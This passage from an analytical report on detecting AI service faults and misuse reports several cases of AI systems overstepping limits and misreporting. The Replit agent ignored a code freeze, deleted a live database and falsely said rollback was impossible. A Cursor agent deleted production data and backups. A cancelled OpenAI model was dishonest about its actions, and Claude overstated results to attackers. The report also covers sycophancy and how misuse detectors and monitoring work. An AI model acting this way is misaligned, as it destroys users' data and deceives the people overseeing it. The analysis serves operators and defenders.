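Anyone could see the fault by showing ChatGPT a bad idea and reading the praise, but outsiders could learn much less about how it had come about. OpenAI had not actively announced the update and gave little detail about the changes in its release notes. In its first post, on 29 April, it blamed the fault on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It did not disclose until its second post, on 2 May, that testers had had doubts and that the release process included no sycophancy test. Someone judging OpenAI's controls on 30 April would have known that the company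 could withdraw an update within days, but not that it had released this one despite those doubts.

### Three faults at Anthropic

GPT-4o's fault reached everyone who used the new version. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes three faults at the company that were harder to find because each affected only some requests.

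| Fault | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers configured for very long texts | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Stray characters appeared, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 days |

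The dates for the misrouted requests end when the fix was first deployed. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service only on 16 September, and the rollout on Amazon's service was still under way when the postmortem appeared.

The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

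Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its staff did not immediately connect them with the change made that day.

Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A calculation shows how little a noisy test can tell when the affected share is small. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers before a fault and p₂ the share afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about this many test answers from each period:

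**n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose the right servers answer 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls from 80% to 79.84%, and the operator needs nearly a million answers from each period to detect the change. With 16% misrouted, it needs about 2,600. If the operator scores each group of servers separately, about 80 answers from each group are enough, because it is comparing 80% directly with 60%. However, the operator has to think of separating the results that way.

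The third fault was difficult to reproduce even when engineers were looking for it. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks at random among the likely ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely ones, and under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the problem. Anthropic removed the workaround the following August, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

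Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis too. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Restricting access to audit logs involves the same trade-off, though there the delay prolongs an attack. Anthropic said it would develop tools for investigating users' reports while still protecting their privacy.

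It also developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. The continuous evaluations would address the misrouting most directly, because a test that sends questions straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the routing software and cannot reveal an error in it.

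For most of August, outsiders had little evidence of a problem except one another's complaints. In a notice of 9 September, part of *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that a fault had affected Sonnet 4 since 5 August, 35 days earlier. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) notes that the company had previously reported a separate problem lasting 56.5 hours in two other models. The 9 September notice listed two faults and described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage". The postmortem eight days later listed three faults and put the peak share at 16%. An outside assessor relying on the 9 September notice would have underestimated the problem, though the notice was unusually frank about the dates.

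### Ways to detect a drop in quality

An operator can send the application a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and check the answers. The shop might ask its assistant fifty questions every hour, including how long customers have to return a parcel. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the score must come from the application or from chance. The method works best when a symptom is unmistakable. If a fault puts Thai characters into 0.8% of English answers at random, about 370 test questions have a 95% chance of revealing it. Detecting a slight loss of accuracy takes a million.

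A fixed set of test questions can reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for. OpenAI had many evaluations in April 2025, but its release process included none for sycophancy. One way to test for sycophancy is to give the model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and see whether the verdict changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct verdict, because the test only checks whether the two verdicts match.

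User feedback comes from real conversations and can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but it is a biased sample. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. People also tend not to report problems if reporting takes effort or if they do not know that they can. If the bias is constant, it may not matter much to an operator looking for changes, because a sudden rise in complaints still suggests that something has changed. But feedback can mislead operators about flattery, as it did for GPT-4o, because users may become more satisfied as the answers get worse.

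User feedback is much more useful when the operator can trace it to the part of the system that produced the answer. OpenAI did this in October 2025, after users had complained for weeks that its programming agent Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed an immediate sign of a problem. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had run the model, and it began sorting more than a hundred reports a day. Some users had complained that answers switched language mid-sentence, which the team traced to a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Separate tests of each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, and the team removed them.

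The investigation found several small problems and no single large one, but it missed at least one fault. According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a release on 1 October had introduced a fault into the Codex command-line program, and it was still there when OpenAI published its findings. The outside developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and instructions for reproducing it, and a fix followed the next day. The fault had lasted about a hundred days, and finding it took nearly all of that time.

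A third approach is for the operator to compare the old and new versions, either on the same questions or in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few odd metaphors asked it to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release. No evaluation had flagged the increase, but a simple word count confirmed it after the researcher suggested the word.

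OpenAI didn't find the cause until a later release, GPT-5.4, had made the habit more obvious. It then separated the answers by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, almost 80 times as many per answer as the rest. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training that personality, and the habit had spread to answers without it. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI understood this, so the habit appeared in that model too.

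Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow change, since every step may look acceptable. OpenAI did not find the first rise in goblins especially alarming. An operator can guard against this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one, or with its saved answers. Rao and colleagues list gradual drift among the things practitioners find hard to detect, and note that tracking performance over long periods requires more records and work. Drift can also occur without a new version if customers start asking different questions, and fixed test questions will not reveal that.

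### Detection in 2026

Seven months after its first postmortem, Anthropic published another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, describes three changes that made Claude Code worse:

| Change | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
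| An instruction limited the length of the model's messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Much of the account resembles the one from 2025. The faults overlapped and affected different users, the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and neither evaluations nor use by Anthropic's staff initially reproduced the faults. The complaints spanned six weeks, according to the title of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the faults.

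Anthropic lowered the reasoning level deliberately, so this was not an undetected error. Its tests had shown that the change slightly reduced performance and made waits much shorter. A message in the program explained the change to users, but the company misjudged how much they would mind.

The deletion bug is a better test of detection. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it at every later step. Claude therefore kept working while forgetting why it had chosen its actions. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and trials by staff. Two unrelated changes helped hide the bug, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers receive. OpenAI's Codex team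 had made the same change for all employees during its investigation the previous October.

This bug may also have shown up in routine metrics. Deleting the reasoning stopped the program from reusing stored work from earlier requests, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An alarm on the rate of reuse might have gone off without anyone judging Claude's answers, though it would not have shown that Claude had become forgetful.

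Weeks of internal testing before release had shown no decline from the length limit. Anthropic found the harm during its investigation, when engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction after four days, the shortest of the six durations in Anthropic's two postmortems. This is only one case, and the engineers were already looking for a fault, but it suggests that a broader evaluation could have stopped the change before release. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it plans to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality.

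There are some signs of improvement. The 2025 faults were in the systems that run the models. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that those systems were working, and the faults were in the product built around them. Better server monitoring may explain this, although Anthropic does not say how it made the check. Anthropic also had two of its models review the code containing the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. Automated review may prevent more such faults as models improve.

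OpenAI's release decisions have changed as well. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled a model planned for October 2026. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI had released GPT-4o's update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, and later promised to let behaviour problems block a release. The cancellation fits that promise. It is evidence of better prevention, but an assessor can infer little from it about how soon OpenAI would notice such a fault in a model already in use.

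Public notices from 2026 suggest that users still provide some of the first warnings. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices, shows that on 15 May the company was investigating "reports of GPT 5.5 performing worse for some users" and applied a remedy about eight and a half hours later. In August, IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) recorded about ten and a half hours of incomplete or malformed answers from another OpenAI model. As far as the notices show, both faults were much shorter than Anthropic's. But the May notice does not record when the answers began to get worse, so the eight and a half hours cover OpenAI's response and not the time it took to detect the fault. Malformed answers are easier to detect than wrong ones, because software can check their format.

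A business that builds on a supplier's model is also an outsider in these cases. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened a notice headed *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. In the first minutes, OpenAI listed three affected programming interfaces and said only that it was investigating a potential issue. If the shop's assistant ran on that model, the staff could not tell from the notice whether the answers had become slower, incomplete or wrong. They could find out by running their own fixed questions and comparing the results with a recent set of normal ones.

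## A misuse campaign detected by Anthropic in 2025

Unlike customers who get bad answers, people who misuse a model have no reason to complain, and their victims may never learn that a model was involved, so a provider has to find most misuse in its own records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one case it discovered, in which a group used Claude Code to break into organisations' networks and collect intelligence. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it.

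### The campaign and the response

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published its report on the campaign in November.

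Anthropic detected the campaign after some of the harm had already happened. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, in which the group extracted passwords and other credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. There is also evidence that the group handed lasting access to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not end that access or recover the data. Notification probably helped the organisations already breached more than the ban did, since the ban mainly protected those the group had not yet reached.

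How much a ten-day response can reduce losses depends on whether the event being assessed is a single intrusion or a whole campaign. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to get into a system and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. A ten-day investigation is too slow to reduce the loss from an intrusion that fast. A campaign against 30 organisations takes longer, so stopping it partway can protect the remaining targets.

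Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so an outsider cannot calculate how long it took to detect. The company says only that the group went unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign, and was eventually detected because its activity was sustained.

Claude often overstated its results to the attackers, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. An investigator who relied only on the logged conversations would have counted too many thefts, so Anthropic had to determine separately which intrusions had succeeded.

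### What outsiders could check

Several security specialists objected that the report gave them little to verify. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. He also said that existing tools could already do what the report described. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A commentary in SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the group to China, and that no government agency had yet publicly confirmed the attribution.

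The complaint about indicators is fair, since Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences. A provider may have reasons to withhold some indicators, such as protecting victims, but the report gives none. Indicators would have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks took place, but would not have shown when Anthropic first noticed the attacks, which matters more for judging its monitoring.

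Anthropic's later practice partly answers the objection. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for several operations and cites outside evidence, including a July 2026 Microsoft report on a method that one of the groups used.

### Why most alerts are false

Misuse on this scale is rare among a provider's conversations, which makes it hard to find even with a good detector. If 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

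This is the base-rate problem. If b is the share of conversations that are malicious (the base rate), q the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent conversations that it flags, then

**Share of alerts that are right = bq / (bq + (1 − b)f)**

Catching more malicious conversations would barely raise the share of alerts that are right. If the detector caught all 100, that share would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. Reducing false flags would help much more. If f fell from 0.1% to 0.01% instead, about 8% of alerts would be right.

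Reviewers would need about 840 hours to check all 10,090 alerts at five minutes each. If they had time for only 1,000, chosen at random, they would find about nine of the 100 malicious conversations. In FAIR-CAM's terms, the provider's recognition would be about 0.09, although its detector catches 90% of malicious conversations.

A second automated check can reduce the number of alerts people have to read. Suppose another model checks every alert, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, which a small team could read in two days. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data on GTG-1002. But the calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If both flag the same harmless questions, many more false alerts will remain.

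### Grouping conversations by account

A provider can also look at whole accounts instead of single conversations. This suits cases like GTG-1002, where Anthropic says each task looked legitimate on its own.

Suppose that the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and that the provider investigates any account with three or more flags. If false flags are independent, meaning that one false flag on an account makes another no more likely, the probability that an innocent account collects at least three is about

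**1,140 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011**

where 1,140 is the number of ways to choose three conversations out of 20. That is about once in a million. Among 500,000 accounts, the provider would expect to investigate fewer than one innocent account. If the 100 malicious conversations came from five accounts, it would almost certainly find all five. Most of its alerts would now be right, with the same detector.

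False flags tend to recur for the same users. A security researcher may ask about software flaws every day, and a detector that wrongly flags one of these questions as an attack will probably flag the next one too. A different detector could repeatedly flag a novelist writing about a poisoner.

Suppose that 2,500 of the accounts belong to security researchers, and that the detector flags 10% of their conversations. The researchers then produce 5,000 false flags, half of the original total, and everyone else produces the other half. The overall false-flag rate is still 0.1%, but each researcher now has about a 32% chance of reaching three flags. The provider would investigate about 800 innocent researchers along with the five attackers, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would again be correct.

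| | Alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | About 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Accounts with three flags, if false flags are independent | 5 or 6 | About 90% |
| Accounts with three flags, if half the false flags fall on researchers | About 810 | 0.6% |

Grouping still reduces the number of cases from about 10,000 to about 800, and 20 conversations give a reviewer more evidence than one. The provider could also wait for ten flags instead of three. In this example, that would clear nearly all of the researchers and still catch the five attackers, because the detector flags 90% of what the attackers do.

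Waiting for more flags delays identification of the attacker. An attacker who holds one conversation an hour would reach three flags after a little over three hours and ten flags after about eleven. Anthropic's 2026 report describes breaches that took two to three hours. Against attacks that fast, a rule that waits for ten flags will often identify the attacker only after the theft, though it can still prevent the next one.

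Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. If each of the 100 malicious conversations came from a different account, the rule of three flags would catch almost none of them. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt to copy the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI evidently had some way to connect those accounts, so a provider can do more than count flags on each one. It might compare payment details, the timing of requests or repeated text. Anthropic found influence operations that had reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, which would give a provider an obvious way to link them.

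Stolen access causes the opposite problem, because one account contains the work of two users. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from customers. These keys are codes that let software use a model and charge the owner, so the hacker's requests were mixed with the owners' legitimate ones. Measuring flagged requests as a share of all requests would work badly here, since a busy customer's normal traffic could hide a few harmful requests.

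### What a ban achieves

A provider can ban an account without outside help, which ends that account's access at once, but keeping the user out is harder. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators OpenAI banned in October 2026 had got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that was trying to use the company's models again a year after OpenAI had exposed it.

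A simple calculation shows why a ban is worth more when detection is fast. Let R be the number of days a banned user needs to get working again, and D the number of days before the provider finds and bans the new account. If the user always returns, then

**Share of time with access = D / (D + R)**

If detection takes ten days and returning takes two, the user has access 83% of the time. If detection takes one day instead, the share falls to 33%. Making it harder to return also helps, but less in this example. If detection and returning each take ten days, the user has access half the time. The return time, R, depends on how much time and money the banned person needs to get a replacement account, which a provider can try to measure.

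Providers try to affect both quantities. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI acted against a scam network in Cambodia in August 2026, it banned the accounts and blocked new registrations. Anthropic says it uses what it learns from a case to build automatic detectors for similar activity. This should shorten D if the user comes back with the same habits, but D may stay the same if the user changes them.

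Banned attackers can regain access by buying compromised accounts. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* relays Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Higher prices make it more expensive to return, so bans and other restrictions may be having some effect. But Google also reports growing demand, which alone could push up prices. Banning a stolen account also interrupts service for a customer who did nothing wrong, while the thief can move on to another stolen key.

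Banned users can also go to another company or run a model on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The operation that returned to OpenAI in 2025 was also using other companies' tools to make videos. A ban then lowers the residual risk of one provider's application but may not make the victims any safer. Anthropic says it shares information about such cases with industry partners and authorities, and OpenAI says it does so with authorities. This could help another provider recognise the same people.

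Some operations hardly need the model. The Russian group that OpenAI banned in October 2026 had set up a false research centre in Latin America, and it used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of the centre's published material seemed to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Losing ChatGPT would have inconvenienced the group somewhat, but OpenAI's report exposing the centre may have done it more damage than the ban.

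### Threat reports as evidence of monitoring

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish reports like this several times a year, or close to it. An assessor would most like to know how long the provider takes to detect misuse, but the durations given for recent cases measure other things.

| Provider and date of report | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Ten days | The investigation after detection |
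| Anthropic, September 2026 | About three weeks in one case, a month in another | Attackers' use of stolen API keys |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About five months | From an action that the operators dated to May until OpenAI's report |
| Google, September 2026 | Less than six hours | The time an attacker needed to build and launch a large theft of credentials |

The two periods in Anthropic's 2026 report come closest to measuring detection and response time. Each covers both together if a ban ended the attackers' use of the keys, but an attacker may also stop because a key's owner has cancelled it. OpenAI's five months include the investigation and the writing of the report, so they give only an upper limit on the time from that one action to the ban. Google's figure, which CyberInsider reports, is for the attacker's speed. It shows how fast a defence would have to be but doesn't measure the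 speed of Google's own defence. These figures can't be used to rank the three companies.

Google's latest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 16 November 2026), covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as its own Gemini models. Google also draws on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for victims. Google therefore sees attacks that a model provider alone would not, but its reports are harder to use as evidence about the monitoring of Gemini, because a case may have come to light when a victim called Mandiant. In May 2026 Google said that its early discovery of one planned mass attack may have prevented it. This is good evidence of Google's threat research in general, but a reader can infer little from it about Google's logs of Gemini conversations.

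Anthropic says it disrupted a French advertising company's network of about 70 false news sites early, before the network had built a real audience. The company had registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites were several months old by then. They had published at least 8,913 articles. This does not establish that detection was slow, because the company may not have used Claude from the beginning. Anthropic was early in the sense that little harm had occurred, which is arguably the sense that matters for residual risk. An influence operation needs time to find readers, so monitoring that takes weeks can still prevent most of the harm.

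The reports are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has certain controls. It could hardly have reconstructed the GTG-1002 campaign and responded to it without detailed records of what the accounts had done, staff to investigate and the authority to ban users. A provider could invent such a case, but the authorities and victims it claims to have notified might contradict it.

Such reports are much weaker evidence of how often those controls work, because they do not show how many campaigns the provider missed. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations. A provider that caught nine of ten operations could publish the same report as one that caught nine of 900. A report may be long because the provider detects misuse well, faces a lot of it, or spends more on publishing.

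The choice of cases adds a further bias. Anthropic states that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. This could make its monitoring look worse than it is, because sophisticated groups probably take longer to detect than ordinary fraudsters, whom the company may ban within minutes and never write about. It could also make the monitoring look better, since a company has little reason to publish a case it handled badly unless someone else is likely to reveal it.

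The origin of a case can be more informative than its outcome. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, All Eyes on Wagner. The tip suggests that Anthropic's detectors had not yet detected the operation, although the account had been producing content for it daily. Anthropic says that it explains the origin of each influence case, so an assessor could count how many started with a tip. This count would be less reliable than the one from Microsoft's incident database, because Microsoft's engineers recorded incidents whether or not they were interesting enough to publish.

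Providers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the dates of the first harmful use, the first alert and the last ban for every case. For GTG-1002, Anthropic has published only the approximate date of detection and the length of the investigation that followed.

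## Two incidents with different speeds: the Drift data theft and the Replit deletion

Anthropic published few dates for the GTG-1002 campaign, but another data theft from the same summer is much better documented. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens held by Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, to copy customer data from many companies. A month earlier, Replit's programming agent had deleted a customer's live database, apparently within seconds. A faster response could have reduced the theft, but nobody could have responded fast enough to stop the deletion.

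### The theft through Drift's tokens

Drift is a chatbot owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a code that lets one program use another without a password. Anyone who steals a token can use it too, unless the receiving service checks where it comes from.

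The cause was stolen credentials, not the model's behaviour, and the intruders did not need to send the chatbot any messages. Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which carries findings by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, describes how they got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored its code, and later into Drift's servers at Amazon, where they obtained the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the theft for Google. Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company that lost data, published a timeline of its own case with times given to the second. Together these accounts give the following sequence.

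| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion at Salesloft begins |
| March to June | The intruders download code from GitHub and explore Salesloft's systems |
| 8 August | First known theft from a customer's Salesforce records |
| 12 August | An intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records |
| 17 August | The intruder exports Cloudflare's support tickets |
| 18 August | Last known theft |
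| 20 August | Salesloft detects a problem, revokes the tokens with Salesforce's help and posts a notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Salesloft and Google disclose the theft |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the intruders also held tokens for Drift's email connection |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |

Salesloft took 151 days to detect the intrusion. It revoked the tokens twelve days after the first known data theft and two days after the last, so the revocation may have prevented little or nothing. Zscaler, a security company, revoked its own token when Salesforce alerted it, but its security chief told CyberScoop that this "didn't really matter by that point". Salesloft does not say when the tokens were stolen, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had to revoke them before anyone used them.

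The first public notice was also incomplete. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who read it on 20 August had little reason to search its logs or change its passwords. Cloudflare and Workday, which sells personnel software, learned of the problem three days later.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counted nearly 40 that had publicly said the attacks involved them. The number that lost data probably lies between the two, because the larger figure includes at least one company, Okta, that blocked the attempt, and some victims may have told only their own customers.

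### How early a response had to come

At Cloudflare, the intruder logged in at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the next few days, the intruder counted records, studied how Cloudflare's staff handled support tickets and checked Salesforce's request limits. About 21 hours after the login, a broad query returned some ticket data. The main export began about 109 hours after the login and took three minutes and 22 seconds.

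The event speed was thus about four and a half days, but most of the loss came in the last few minutes. The earlier loss formula assumes that losses grow evenly, so it would understate the value of a quick response here. If Cloudflare had reviewed these logins once a day, recognised the intruder's and needed twelve hours to respond, it would have ended the access within 36 hours of the login, three days before the export. It might still have lost the data that the first query returned.

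Cloudflare now recommends alarms on both large exports and logins from unfamiliar locations. In its own case, the login alarm would have given staff more than four days to act. The export alarm would have come too late unless it blocked the export automatically.

The login would also have been fairly easy to recognise. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, which, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, were available before the attack. A rule that reported logins from any other address would have caught the intruder without judging the content of the queries.

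Other victims may have had less time. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, suspects that a single script attacked all the companies at once, because Okta saw only a short burst of attempts. But all the attempts at Okta failed, so the short burst is weak evidence of how long the intruders stayed in the systems they did get into.

### Logs and the credentials in the tickets

The intruder deleted the export job from Cloudflare's Salesforce account 24 seconds after it finished. This removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Larsen and colleagues confirm that deleting jobs did not affect the logs, and they recommend checking three kinds of record:

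- sign-ins by the Drift application;
- unusual activity by the Drift user account, in Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs;
- entries that contain the text of each query.

The query text matters most for working out what data was taken, because it shows which fields the intruder requested. Customers could also ask Salesforce for the queries.

Searching the logs was worthwhile even for companies that had heard nothing from Salesloft. Elastic, a software company, received no notification but investigated anyway and found that the Drift email connection had exposed one of its accounts. Salesloft had at first told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected.

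The logs also helped limit further loss. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted credentials, and saw them search the stolen data for passwords and access keys, which people often paste into support tickets. A stolen password or key stays useful to a thief until someone changes it, so a quick response can still prevent a second break-in after the first theft.

Cloudflare searched the stolen tickets, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them. But it could not change its customers' passwords for other services, and it warned those customers 16 days after the export.

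### What would have reduced the theft

Okta, which sells login software, prevented the loss by having its Salesforce account accept Drift's token only from approved IP addresses. The stolen token therefore did not work from the intruders' machines, as Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains. Salesforce already supported this restriction, and its *Security Advisories* had warned in February 2025 that user accounts without it were at risk. But Bradbury says that setting it up can require help from each supplier and days or weeks of testing.

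Removing unused tokens would have taken little effort and protected some companies. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but left its token active, planning to retire it by the end of August once it was sure nothing still used it. Trend Micro reports that the thieves also reached SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer whose token apparently still worked.

Only Salesloft could have protected everyone, by finding the intruders between March and early August. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* quotes a security executive who criticised the company for how long the exposure lasted. Salesloft later improved its logging, which suggests the old logs had weaknesses but does not establish that better logs would have exposed the intruders.

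An outside assessor would have had little chance of predicting any of this. Conversations with the chatbot could not have shown how Salesloft stored its tokens or who was using them. Zscaler had sent Salesloft a security questionnaire, and Zscaler's security chief says that Salesloft passed, as it probably did with hundreds of other customers.

### The deletion by Replit's agent

Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. On the ninth day the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

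Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The application also shared one database between development and live use, so an agent that was supposed to be experimenting could delete real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, which may be why its answer was wrong.

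The claim about the deletion's speed also comes from the agent, which said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had been building the application for nine days, so "months" is doubtful. "Seconds" is plausible for a database of a few thousand records, but no published log confirms it. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is a poor incident record, so an operator should check it against the database's logs.

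Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this change as a beta version. Masad also promised a planning-only mode for the agent, and NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. By 1 August the agent could read Replit's documentation, according to the company's changelog (Palmer, 2025).

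Separating the databases was the most important of these changes, because it would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had behaved the same way. Access to the documentation should make false statements about recovery less likely. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Replit's current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. But if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the application can remove the same column from the production database. Replit flags changes that could delete data and applies them only after the user approves.

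### The deletion at PocketOS

A similar deletion happened nine months later at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day. A press report in AI Incident Database (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent did this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

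Monitoring could not have reduced this loss. Even if software had noticed the request after one second and cut off the agent's access a second later, Railway would already have received the instruction to delete everything.

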